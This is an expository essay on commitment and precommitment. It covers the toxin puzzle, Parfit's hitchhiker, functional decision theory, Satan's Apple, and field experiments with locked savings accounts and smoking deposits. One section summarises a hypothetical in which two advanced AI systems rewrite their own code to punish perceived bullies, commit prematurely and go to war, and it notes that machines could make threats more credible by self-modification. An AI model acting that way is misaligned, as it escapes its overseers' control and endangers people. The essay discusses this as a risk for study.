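The man outside the bar still has his original reasons for going home, since dinner and sleep are as good as before. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) describes a case in which no such reasons remain when it is time to act. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check at midnight whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you are free to change your mind.

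A million dollars is worth a day's illness, but it is hard to form the intention to drink the toxin. At midnight you know that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and that drinking can then only make you ill. So you expect to decide against drinking, and someone who expects that doesn't intend to drink. You also can't form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because if you plan to drop it, you don't have it tonight.

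Kavka rules out the obvious ways to form the intention. You may not make a promise to drink that someone else would hold you to, sign a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would make it easy to intend to drink, because drinking would then be the better choice tomorrow. He also excludes hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts. He remarks that a promise to yourself might work if you were one of the strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but he assumes that you aren't.

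People can form intentions they are free to revise. They have no difficulty making weekend plans, for example, because they don't expect to have good reason to change them. The toxin drinker seems unable to form her intention because she knows in advance that she will have a good reason to change her mind and no reason not to. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and people can no more intend whatever they like than they can believe whatever they like.

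Kavka hedges a little on whether forming the intention is impossible or just extremely difficult. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* distinguishes limits on what anyone can intend at all from limits on what anyone can intend rationally. Limits of the second kind would still allow hypnosis to produce the intention. Someone who has to rely on her own reasoning doesn't get the money under either kind of limit.

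### Two verdicts on the toxin

Bratman thinks you shouldn't drink the toxin. By the afternoon you would clearly do better not to, and unlike the office worker, you have no reason to distrust your judgment. So you ought to reconsider, and if you do, you won't drink. Bratman accepts that a rational person who foresees this will go without the million. Edward McClennen, whose theory of resolute choice favours drinking, replied that a habit of sticking to such plans would be very beneficial and that Bratman should therefore call it reasonable. Bratman sees this as another case of what Smart called rule-worship, because it asks someone to follow a habit for its good results even when she can see that the results this time are bad.

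The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier thinks that you should drink the toxin. In the version he discusses in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the money arrives at midnight and you are to drink at eight the next morning. Suppose that just before midnight someone could strap you to a couch and put a tube in your mouth, with a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. If the donor would accept this as proof of your intention, and you had no better method, you would surely agree to it. You would have a wretched night and then a day's illness, but you would be a millionaire. Gauthier says it must then be better still to decide to drink the toxin and spare yourself the night on the couch.

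Gauthier's opponent grants that you should make up your mind to drink the toxin, if you can, but says that when morning comes, drinking it is irrational. Gauthier replies that the opponent judges each act separately, by its consequences, and that a person who deliberates this way will have a worse life than one who doesn't, even if all she wants is for her life to go well. He instead judges whole ways of deliberating by their effects, including the choices they make possible. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, and this makes drinking rational, because being the sort of person who drinks the toxin makes the million available.

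Macintosh (2022) doesn't think people should carry out every intention they form. One of his principles is that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. This principle doesn't rule out drinking the toxin in the toxin puzzle, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Bratman instead compares drinking with not drinking from the time of the drink onward, when the choice can no longer affect whether one gets the million.

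The couch example doesn't prove as much as Gauthier wants. The straps get the toxin into you because you can't move at eight o'clock, but someone who has only made up her mind can put the glass down. Making up her mind is an easier method only if it works. Gauthier can say that it works for anyone who accepts his account of rationality, and this seems right. For a convinced Gauthierian, the intention is a commitment in the full sense, because she drinks even though every remaining consequence counts against drinking. But her conviction has to last until morning. If she is converted to Bratman's view overnight, she doesn't drink and still keeps the million. She can't plan on being converted, because the scan would detect the plan, but only her opinion about rationality prevents the conversion.

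### Reasons out of nothing

If deciding to go home can make it rational for the office worker to walk past a bar, the decision seems to give him a reason he didn't have before. Verbeek contrasts this with buying a non-refundable ticket to a conference, which changes the facts and therefore what there is reason to do. The office worker's decision leaves the bar and his dinner as they were. The bootstrapping objection is that if decisions could create reasons, people could give themselves reasons to do pointless or terrible things just by deciding to do them.

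The philosopher John Broome answers that the decision creates a requirement instead of a reason. Suppose someone aims at world domination and can achieve it only by killing 5,000 people. His aim gives him no reason to kill anyone. Consistency requires him either to kill them or to give up the aim, and obviously he should give it up. Similarly, the office worker must either go home or abandon his decision. Verbeek objects that this requirement does nothing to stop the worker from dropping his decision. He can satisfy it by changing his mind and going in for a beer, much as the smoker could release himself from his promise by deciding to smoke.

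Govert den Hartogh, a Dutch philosopher, compares the earlier decision to advice from someone better placed to judge. A patient takes the antibiotics her doctor orders without reviewing the evidence herself, because the doctor is more likely to be right. In the same way, the man outside the bar has reason to defer to the decision he made at the office, when he could think more clearly. He already had a reason to avoid last-minute mistakes, and following the decision is a way to do that, so the decision doesn't create a reason from nothing. It loses its authority if he learns something important he didn't know at the office, or if he has good grounds to trust his present judgment.

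Verbeek accepts this for the bar but thinks that other decisions do create reasons outright. In his example, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. When it lands tails, fairness gives her a reason to choose Jane. Broome replied that the reason comes from the fact that Peter would have had the treat on heads, and Verbeek answered that this is a fact only because she had decided it. Verbeek seems to be right about the mother, but her decision settled what was fair between two other people. The office worker was deciding only for himself, so her case is weak evidence that his decision gives him a reason.

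Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that resolutions give people reasons similar to those that come from promises. If so, a person might still have a reason to keep a resolution after temptation has changed his judgment about what is best. But the similarity also brings back the problem of self-release, since the person who made the resolution is the one who would have to hold himself to it.

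Bratman's reply to the objection is more modest. He claims that an intention affects which options a person considers, not that it is a reason of the ordinary kind. It has this authority because planning helps people with limited time and attention to get what they want. Someone writing a book can justify the sacrifices of the first year if she knows that she won't abandon it at every setback. Friends are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who doesn't keep cancelling. This seems a good answer, because the benefits of stable plans are real and a decision alone doesn't create them. But it means that the case for leaving a plan alone weakens as reconsidering it gets easier.

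### When reconsidering costs nothing

Bratman remarks that people are not "frictionless deliberators", and in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (2012) the philosopher Luca Ferrero asks what would change if they were. He imagines agents that can deliberate instantly, with full information and a stable outlook. They aren't all-powerful, so they still have to do long projects one step at a time. Ferrero thinks they can't rationally intend such a project unless they believe they will keep approving of it until it is finished. But they don't have to settle questions in advance or hold on to their earlier intentions. An agent that forgot yesterday's decision could work out the answer again at once, and it would carry on as before if the case for the project hadn't changed.

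Ferrero says that for ordinary people, an intention works as a summary of earlier reasoning. It is irrational to drop it if they think they remember it correctly, that it is still warranted, and that they have little capacity to deliberate again, unless they find an alternative that is just as well supported. This requirement doesn't apply if they have plenty of capacity to deliberate. If reconsidering cost the theatregoer nothing instead of $15, he should go to the quartet even if it were only a dollar better.

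Ferrero gives these agents a stable outlook, so they are never in the office worker's position, and he leaves open how a rational agent should deal with strong temptation. Suppose an agent can reconsider instantly and without effort but expects its preferences to change. Verbeek's argument may still apply to it, because that argument also rests on distrust of one's own judgment, and an agent can think fast and still think badly. But the earlier decision is worth deferring to only if the agent can't tell whether its judgment is distorted. If it could tell, it could correct any distortion it found. If it found none, it would have no more reason to bind itself than Verbeek's eleven-year-old, Mark.

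Coordination with other people gives such an agent less reason to keep its plans than one might expect. If a friend is waiting at a restaurant, then whenever the agent reconsiders, it will count that as a reason to go, and usually it will go. But the friend can rely on the agent only as long as its reasons stay much the same, because it won't go if something clearly better comes up.

According to Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Bratman later moved from basing plans on the practical need for stability to basing them on an account of what it takes to be fully an agent. Under the resulting test, as given in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, you would be glad at the end if you stuck to your resolution and would regret it if you didn't. The office worker passes, assuming that he will be glad of his sleep in the morning. The toxin drinker fails, since hardly anyone would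 regret keeping a million dollars and pouring the toxin away. The test doesn't mention the effort of thinking, so it could also apply to an agent that reconsiders effortlessly. But Verbeek points out that the regret a man expects to feel tomorrow is already a consideration for him outside the bar. An agent that reconsidered there would go home because of that regret, whether or not it had decided anything beforehand.

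Gauthier's argument also applies to an agent that can reconsider instantly and without effort. The billionaire pays for an intention, and such an agent would like the million as much as anyone else. It can't count on being too busy or distracted at eight in the morning to reconsider, so it will get the money only if it would still choose to drink after reconsidering.

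## A promise to pay after the rescue

In the toxin puzzle, a brain scanner detects an intention and a billionaire pays for it in advance. A year after that puzzle was published, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*, with a stranger in place of the scanner. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight and he stops the only other driver around. He can't pay her now, but he promises her a large reward if she drives him home. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying her would be worse for him. He knows he would break the promise, so she can tell he is lying, and he spends the night in the desert.

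Deciding to pay would get him home, but Parfit argues that the traveller can't decide to do something he knows he won't do, which is also what stops Kavka's toxin drinker. The traveller also can't get home by sincerely but wrongly believing that he would pay, because Parfit assumes he would believe this only if it were true. Without that assumption, a traveller who was good at fooling himself could get a free ride from a driver who only detects lies.

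Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a traveller dying in the desert, whose death would be a loss equivalent to $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to town if she will then pay $1,000 from a cash machine. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive but can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

### The traveller's odds

Suppose the driver predicts whether a traveller will pay with the same accuracy, *p*, for those who would and those who wouldn't, and that rescue is worth 1,000,000 and death 0. A traveller who would pay gets a lift only when the driver predicts correctly, and has 999,000 left after paying 1,000, so her expected value is *p* × 999,000. A traveller who wouldn't pay gets a lift only when the driver is wrong, but keeps the full 1,000,000, so her expected value is (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000. The two are equal when *p* is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about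 0.5003, and above that it is better to be someone who would pay.

| Probability that the driver is right | Would pay | Would not pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 499,500 | 500,000 | −500 |
| 0.6 | 599,400 | 400,000 | 199,400 |
| 0.75 | 749,250 | 250,000 | 499,250 |
| 0.99 | 989,010 | 10,000 | 979,010 |
| 1 | 999,000 | 0 | 999,000 |

The driver only has to predict slightly better than a coin toss, because the payment is so small compared with the value of the rescue. If she asked for 500,000, she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

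A traveller who decides afresh in town and looks only at what will happen next won't pay. The driver has already made her prediction, so however accurate the driver is, the traveller will have 999,000 if she pays and 1,000,000 if she doesn't. With a 99% accurate driver, such a traveller has one chance in a hundred of getting out of the desert. This is a case of time inconsistency, because paying stops being the best plan once she is safe, but it doesn't come from impatience or temptation. The office worker expected to want something different outside the bar, whereas this traveller values her life and her money in town exactly as she did in the desert.

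Suppose she could buy a bond that forced her to pay the driver. If she had to buy it whether or not the driver then stopped, she should spend at most the difference in the last column, which is 979,010 for the 99% accurate driver. The bond's penalty only has to exceed 1,000 to make paying the driver cheaper than forfeiting. If she could cancel the bond in town for 400, she would do so and save 600. The driver would foresee this, so the bond would be worthless to her. If cancelling cost 1,100, she would pay the driver instead, and the bond would be worth as much as one she could never cancel.

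A traveller stranded in the desert has nowhere to buy a bond, so she can't make this kind of precommitment there. Yudkowsky and Soares also object that precommitment takes foresight and can use up resources. She would have to arrange it before her car broke down, when she may not have expected to need it.

### Causal and functional decision theory

On causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. As Yudkowsky and Soares write it, the agent picks the act *a* that maximizes

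E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

where E(V) is the expected value of the outcome and *x* is what the agent has observed. The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to *a* and recalculates only what the act causes. Paying in town doesn't cause the earlier rescue, so the traveller treats the rescue as settled and keeps her $1,000. Evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act it would be best news to learn it had chosen, leads to the same result here. She already knows she is in town, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news.

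Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the agent asks which output of that function would be best. It picks the *a* that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

where P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a map of what depends on what. The agent now varies the output of its own decision procedure, along with everything that depends on that output. This includes the driver's prediction, because the driver made it by working out how the traveller decides. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's answer, but if one gives 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so will the other if it works properly.

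The traveller in town therefore compares 989,010 with 10,000 and pays. She knows she is already safe, but she uses this only to identify the decision she is considering, which is what to do on finding herself in town. She doesn't treat the rescue as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such agents don't need binding precommitments, because they act as they would ideally have precommitted to act.

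This traveller can reconsider as often as she likes and will still pay. She hasn't made a commitment, since she doesn't want to do anything else. She leaves the choice to her later judgment, which the driver can rely on.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. This overlooks that a traveller who has posted a bond has a reason to pay after the rescue, to avoid forfeiting it, which a traveller without a bond lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their argument relies on the results, since drivers rescue people who will pay.

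They also compare the hitchhiker with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. They note that most people think an agent who sees two full boxes should take both, although many of the same people think the traveller should pay. The two cases have the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because of how the cases are described. In the desert, for instance, keeping the money means betraying someone who saved your life. But if gratitude explains why we think the traveller should pay, that intuition is poor evidence for functional decision theory.

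A more serious difficulty is that an agent using the theory must work out what would happen if a function gave a different output than it does. That is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula assumes the agent already has a map of the dependencies, and they don't know how it would build one from experience.

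This matters even in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision function to judging the agent by reputation. But a reputation is a record of past behaviour, and it isn't obvious whether a prediction based on that record depends on the traveller's decision function or is only correlated with it. Suppose the driver predicts payment because she has noticed that people in good boots usually pay. A functional decision theorist in good boots would then keep the money, because the prediction depends on the boots rather than on the traveller's decision function. So whether such a traveller pays depends on how she thinks the driver made the prediction, and the theory doesn't yet include a method for working that out.

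### Keeping to the plan

McClennen's resolute choice is closer to ordinary ideas about keeping one's word. In the desert, a resolute traveller settles on the best plan, which is to accept the lift and pay in town. Once there, she pays because that was the plan, although nothing prevents her from dropping it. Unlike the functional decision theorist, she needs to have made a plan beforehand.

The main reason to doubt that this works comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), who argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that an agent who can abandon a plan, and will do better by abandoning it, has a compelling reason to do so, whatever she declared earlier. The traveller's reason is the thousand dollars saved by not paying. A resolute chooser can reply that this argument assumes only later consequences count, which she denies. But she still has to explain why a plan should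 guide her once she has everything it was meant to get her.

In Gauthier's theory of constrained maximization, a straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her at each point, while a constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. If others can tell the two apart, they will make agreements only with the constrained maximizer. The traveller should therefore be a constrained maximizer, and Gauthier thinks it is then rational for her to pay in town, just as he thinks it is rational to drink the toxin.

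Parfit considers an argument of this kind and points out that it might be best to seem trustworthy without being so. He then rules out this option by imagining that cheap, accurate lie detectors have made deception impossible. It would then be better for everyone to be trustworthy, but he denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when doing so would leave one worse off.

Parfit's counterexample involves two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island. He makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses the bomb to force the other to work for him. The other can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats and believes it rational to do so, because threatening such a person is pointless. He makes this change because the benefit is large and the risk is small. One day the first man forgets about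 the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the second man gives him a coconut. The second man refuses, and they die. Parfit says it was rational to acquire the disposition but not to refuse to give up the coconut.

Macintosh's principle that one should not act on an intention one would have been better off without would block this result. The islander was better off as a slave than he would be dead, so he should hand over the coconut. The traveller is much better off rescued and $1,000 poorer than she would have been if she had never been willing to pay, so she should pay. But an islander who followed this principle would give in whenever refusing meant death. The other man could see that, so threats would work again and the islander would still be a slave.

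Parfit has another argument that the principle doesn't answer. Suppose the theory that we should always do what is best for ourselves implies that we should try to believe it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for us. That belief contradicts the theory, so it is false if the theory is true. And if the theory is false, what it implies about useful beliefs isn't evidence for anything. So Gauthier needs an independent reason to think that rationality applies primarily to ways of deliberating and only secondarily to acts.

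### Making oneself irrational

Parfit thinks the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can, and that he will then act irrationally when he pays. Parfit doesn't see this as a contradiction, and gives the example of an armed robber who breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless he opens the safe. Giving in would be dangerous, because the robber may kill them all to avoid being identified. The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he takes it. When the robber threatens his children, he says that he loves them and tells the robber to go ahead. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

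It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though almost everything he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". He thinks it can also be voluntary, as when Kate, a writer, works herself into exhaustion because she cares so much about her books. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would work less only if she cared less, and then her work would bore her.

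Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange that the correct theory of rationality could be one people should hide from their loved ones, who might adopt it and do worse. Parfit had already denied that this is a problem. He thinks a theory can be true even if it would be better for everyone to believe something else, and it is hard to see why the truth about rationality should be convenient.

A practical difficulty seems more serious. The robber's victim needs the drug to work only until the danger has passed, but the traveller has to stay trustworthy after that, until he has paid. If he could undo the change on the edge of town, it would be in his interest to do so, and the driver would have foreseen this in the desert. Parfit's solution therefore requires a change of character that the traveller can't easily reverse, or one he has some other reason to keep, such as wanting future lifts. His character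 would then bind him to pay, as a penalty otherwise might.

### Satan's Apple

An agent that can't bind itself can also do badly when nobody is predicting what it will do. In a case that Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can take any number, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) makes the first piece half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Each piece's value to Eve equals its size, and losing Eden has a value of −10. Each offer takes half as long as the one before, so Satan finishes in two minutes.

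If Eve is going to take only finitely many of the other pieces, taking the first gives her an extra ½ and does no harm. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden anyway and may as well have the extra ½. So she takes the first piece, and since the same reasoning applies to every other piece, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had refused everything she would have had 0, and if she had stopped after ten pieces she would have had about 0.999.

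The reasoning fails if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that although each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, it doesn't follow that she should take them all. She has no best choice, since she could always add another piece to any finite number, but she has many good ones. If she instead chooses one piece at a time, and is sure that no choice will influence later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will still do better to take the next piece when Satan offers it.

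To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues have infinitely many advisors choose for Eve. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece, and wants only what is best for her. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should take piece 37, and the others should reason the same way. Arntzenius and colleagues consider that he might refuse it because the other advisors probably think as he does. As causal decision theorists, they reject this reasoning, though it resembles the reasoning that leads a functional decision theorist to pay the driver.

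They think Eve comes to ruin because she can't bind herself, which they don't consider a flaw in her reasoning. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later analysis of the case, points out that such agents are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of deals that each look acceptable but together leave the agent poorer, even though their preferences have no obvious flaw.

Even binding would have to be extremely reliable to save Eve. Suppose she binds herself to refuse every piece, but each time has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of slipping and taking it. Over infinitely many offers, the probability that she takes infinitely many pieces is 1.

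Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a man for whom a revisable plan is enough. Fred has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. If he can decide at the start to keep saying "1", and doing so makes him more likely to win, it would be irrational not to. He is free to drop this plan but never gains anything by dropping it, whereas Eve gives up some apple whenever she sticks to a plan to stop, and the hitchhiker gives up $1,000 by paying as he promised.

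### Is the lack of a bond an excuse?

Meacham distinguishes two senses in which an agent may be able to bind herself. She may have extra options, so that at any point she can choose an act that leads directly to the result of any plan she likes, or extra willpower, so that she always does what she has planned. He argues that only the extra options would help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because she would stop being such an agent if she carried out a plan that conflicts with the theory. A causal decision theorist with extra willpower would therefore still not withdraw the money to pay her rescuer.

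Meacham then questions whether Arntzenius and colleagues can excuse the theory by blaming Eve's inability to bind herself. Their defence relies on what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham compares this with a defence of CDT in another puzzle, in which a man must spend the next day in Damascus or Aleppo and knows that Death has almost certainly predicted which. As soon as the man settles on one city, he has reason to think he would be safer in the other. Some philosophers reply that he could toss a coin. Meacham objects that a man with a coin Death can't predict is in a different and much better situation, because he has an even chance of surviving. In the same way, an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem from the Eve who can't.

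This seems right. It would be a good excuse that Eve can't bind herself if no theory could help her without binding, but Meacham constructs one that can. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy specifies what to do in every decision the agent might face. The agent ranks these strategies by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) · iu(*w*)

where ic and iu are the probabilities and values she started with, and the sum covers every possible outcome *w*. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for the decision in front of her. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. This takes no willpower and no earlier planning. Eve may stop taking pieces at some point, and the hitchhiker pays.

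People often ask Meacham why an agent should go by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He answers that this challenge begs the question if it assumes that standard decision theory defines what is reasonable. He thinks we should judge his theory by whether its verdicts seem right. That won't persuade someone who thinks the hitchhiker should keep her money. The hitchhiker also has to go on accepting his theory until she has paid, much as a Gauthierian has to stay convinced until she drinks the toxin.

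### Committing too soon

The hitchhiker and Eve would both do better if they could bind themselves. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the opposite danger, in which agents bind themselves before they know enough. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in and yield to credible threats themselves.

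When two agents like this meet, the one that commits first has a great advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, since the other driver must now swerve or crash. If both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo uses "first" to describe what each agent knows, not clock time, so an agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. Both agents would benefit if each took time to learn about the other before committing, but each is under pressure to commit while it still knows very little.

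Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that think briefly about this problem and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Both are standard ways of dividing the gains from an agreement. Years later the two systems meet and end up at war.

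For example, suppose two agents can divide $100 but get nothing if they disagree, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is $100 for the first and $50 for the second, so they get about $67 and $33. If each has bound itself to insist on the solution that favours it, they demand about $117 between them, and each regards the other as the bully. Parfit's islanders meet with disaster in a similar way, after one has made himself carry out every threat and the other has made himself ignore them.

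Agents that act as they would have precommitted to act don't automatically avoid the problem. Kokotajlo discusses "updateless" agents, which follow a policy without revising it in light of what they later learn, and says becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Such an agent still has to decide how long to think before it settles on a policy. He also thinks threats would be more credible from machines that can commit themselves by altering their own code.

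*The Commitment Races problem* describes its own claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and leaves open whether the problem is big. It acknowledges that people in ordinary life usually have a reputation to protect, so even a selfish child may refuse to hand over his lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. The danger is greatest when the stakes are high enough to outweigh concern for reputation, or when reputation matters little.

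An agent that keeps the power to revise its commitments can back out of a disaster but is less likely to win the race. If a driver in Chicken has a spare steering wheel under her seat and the other driver knows about it, throwing the first one away won't make him swerve. Whether it is worth giving up that power depends on how much the agent knows when it commits. The hitchhiker knows what the driver wants and what the lift is worth, so she risks very little by binding herself to pay. Kokotajlo's two machines bind themselves long before they know who they will be dealing with. He says that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned about updatelessness, and that he is now glad he had no way to actually commit himself.

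## Savings accounts with early withdrawal

The hitchhiker's bond is worth having only if cancelling it costs her more than the $1,000 she would save by not paying. Banks offer something similar to people who don't trust themselves with money. A saver can put money in an account where withdrawing it before a date she chooses is expensive, slow or impossible, and a smoker can hand over a deposit that he loses if he keeps smoking. Economists have tested such products in field experiments by offering them to randomly chosen people and comparing those people with others who didn't get the offer. The comparison shows whether the product made a difference, which we can't tell about a private resolution just from seeing someone keep it.

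### Fees and delays

Suppose the agent that had to choose between 10 at time 1 and 15 at time 2 keeps its money in a savings account. As before, an immediate fee stops it from taking the 10 only if the fee is at least 2.5. A fee of 10% leaves it with 9 and a fee of 20% leaves it with 8. Both are more than 7.5, which is what the later 15 is worth to it at time 1, so it withdraws anyway and ends up poorer than if there had been no fee.

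A one-period delay on withdrawals stops the agent from taking the 10 early, even if withdrawing is free. The agent values any future payment at half its amount, however distant. If it asks for the 10 at time 1, the money arrives at time 2 and is worth only 5 to it, against 7.5 for the 15. In this example the 10 would arrive no sooner than the 15, so the agent would have no reason to ask for it anyway. But the delay would work just as well if the 15 came at time 3, because the 15 would still be worth 7.5. The agent can always withdraw without a fee, and the constraint still changes what it does. In Hobbes's terms, it can't be free when it wills, but only one period later, and it wants the 10 only if it can have it immediately.

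Suppose the agent's values change permanently at time 1, so that the smaller payment is worth 20 and the larger one is still worth 15. A delayed withdrawal then counts for 10, which is more than the 7.5 for the larger payment. The agent asks for the money and gets it a period later, so the delay only postpones the withdrawal. In an emergency, by contrast, the smaller payment might be worth 20 if it arrives at once but only the usual 10 if it arrives later.

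| Constraint | Temptation | Lasting change of values | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Withdraws (10 against 7.5) | Withdraws (20 against 7.5) | Withdraws (20 against 7.5) |
| Fee of 3 | Waits (7 against 7.5) | Withdraws (17 against 7.5) | Withdraws (17 against 7.5) |
| Delay of one period | Waits (5 against 7.5) | Withdraws a period later (10 against 7.5) | Waits (5 against 7.5) |
| No early withdrawal | Waits | Waits | Waits |

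A withdrawal delay is the least burdensome way to deal with temptation, but it doesn't help a saver who needs money for a hospital today. With an early withdrawal fee, she can pay to get the money immediately. Of the three, only a complete lock binds an agent whose values have really changed, which may or may not be good.

### A locked account in Mindanao

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The economists surveyed 1,777 of the bank's existing or former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. Marketers visited the first group, encouraged them to save, and offered them a new account that barred withdrawals until the client reached a date or target amount of their choice. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients earned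 nothing extra for giving up access to their money. The second group received the same encouragement in a visit but no offer, and the third received no visit. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

The bank would release the money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. A client with a target amount could also borrow the shortfall from a friend for five minutes and then withdraw everything, but Ashraf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had. Most clients bought a locked money box to keep at home. The bank held the key, but the box was easy to break.

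After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the account than in the group that received no visit. The difference was about 80% of clients' initial savings. This average includes everyone who turned the account down. Ashraf and colleagues put the gain at about 1,715 pesos for those who opened one.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. If the account did nothing, a difference of at least 411 pesos would turn up by chance almost one time in ten. The first group saved 288 pesos more than the group that had only the visit, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The account does better on a measure that a few large savers can't distort. Clients in the first group were 6.4 percentage points more likely than those who had only the visit to raise their savings by more than 20%.

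The account also didn't require clients to deposit money, though it stopped them from withdrawing it. After a year, half of the accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Their owners hadn't broken any rule, because they had committed only to not withdrawing. Automatic transfers would have helped, but only two of the 202 clients chose them. The others often declined because they didn't use their other accounts regularly enough.

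During the year, 110 of the accounts locked until a set date reached that date, and their owners could withdraw the money. All but one renewed the lock. Some could have earned more interest in another of the bank's accounts, so Ashraf and colleagues think the owners valued the restriction. That may be right, but renewing is also less trouble than deciding what to do with the money, and many of these accounts probably held very little.

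### A deposit against cigarettes

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to test a contract under which people could forfeit their savings, instead of one that locked them. The study covered 2,000 smokers whom the bank's marketers approached in the street, 781 of whom were offered a contract to quit. Smokers who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, and in most cases a collector visited every week for six months to take further deposits. At the end they took a urine test. If they passed, they got all their money back without interest. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

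Only 83 smokers (11%) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, around a fifth of a month's income and roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months. Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test, with no deposit at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on what one assumes about people who weren't tested. This is a large effect, since Giné and colleagues put the control group's pass rate between 8.9% and 14.7%. Another group of smokers received pocket cards with pictures of diseased lungs and bad teeth, which made no detectable difference.

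Most of those who signed lost their money, however. At six months, 29 passed and 54 failed. Fourteen of the 29 and seven of the 54 passed the later surprise test, so about a quarter of those who signed were not smoking a year after they joined.

The smokers who passed at six months had about 1,080 pesos at stake on average, and those who failed had 277. The smokers chose how much to deposit, and Giné and colleagues warn against inferring from this difference that larger deposits helped people quit. Someone who is already smoking again has good reason to stop making deposits.

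Three clients later gave interviews. Two had quit smoking for good and thought they would have stopped at some point anyway. The third worked in a go-go bar, where customers and colleagues kept offering her free cigarettes. She turned them down while she was afraid of losing her savings, and started smoking again some time after she got her savings back. If her account is accurate, the contract was a commitment for as long as it lasted.

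### Savers who set their own penalties

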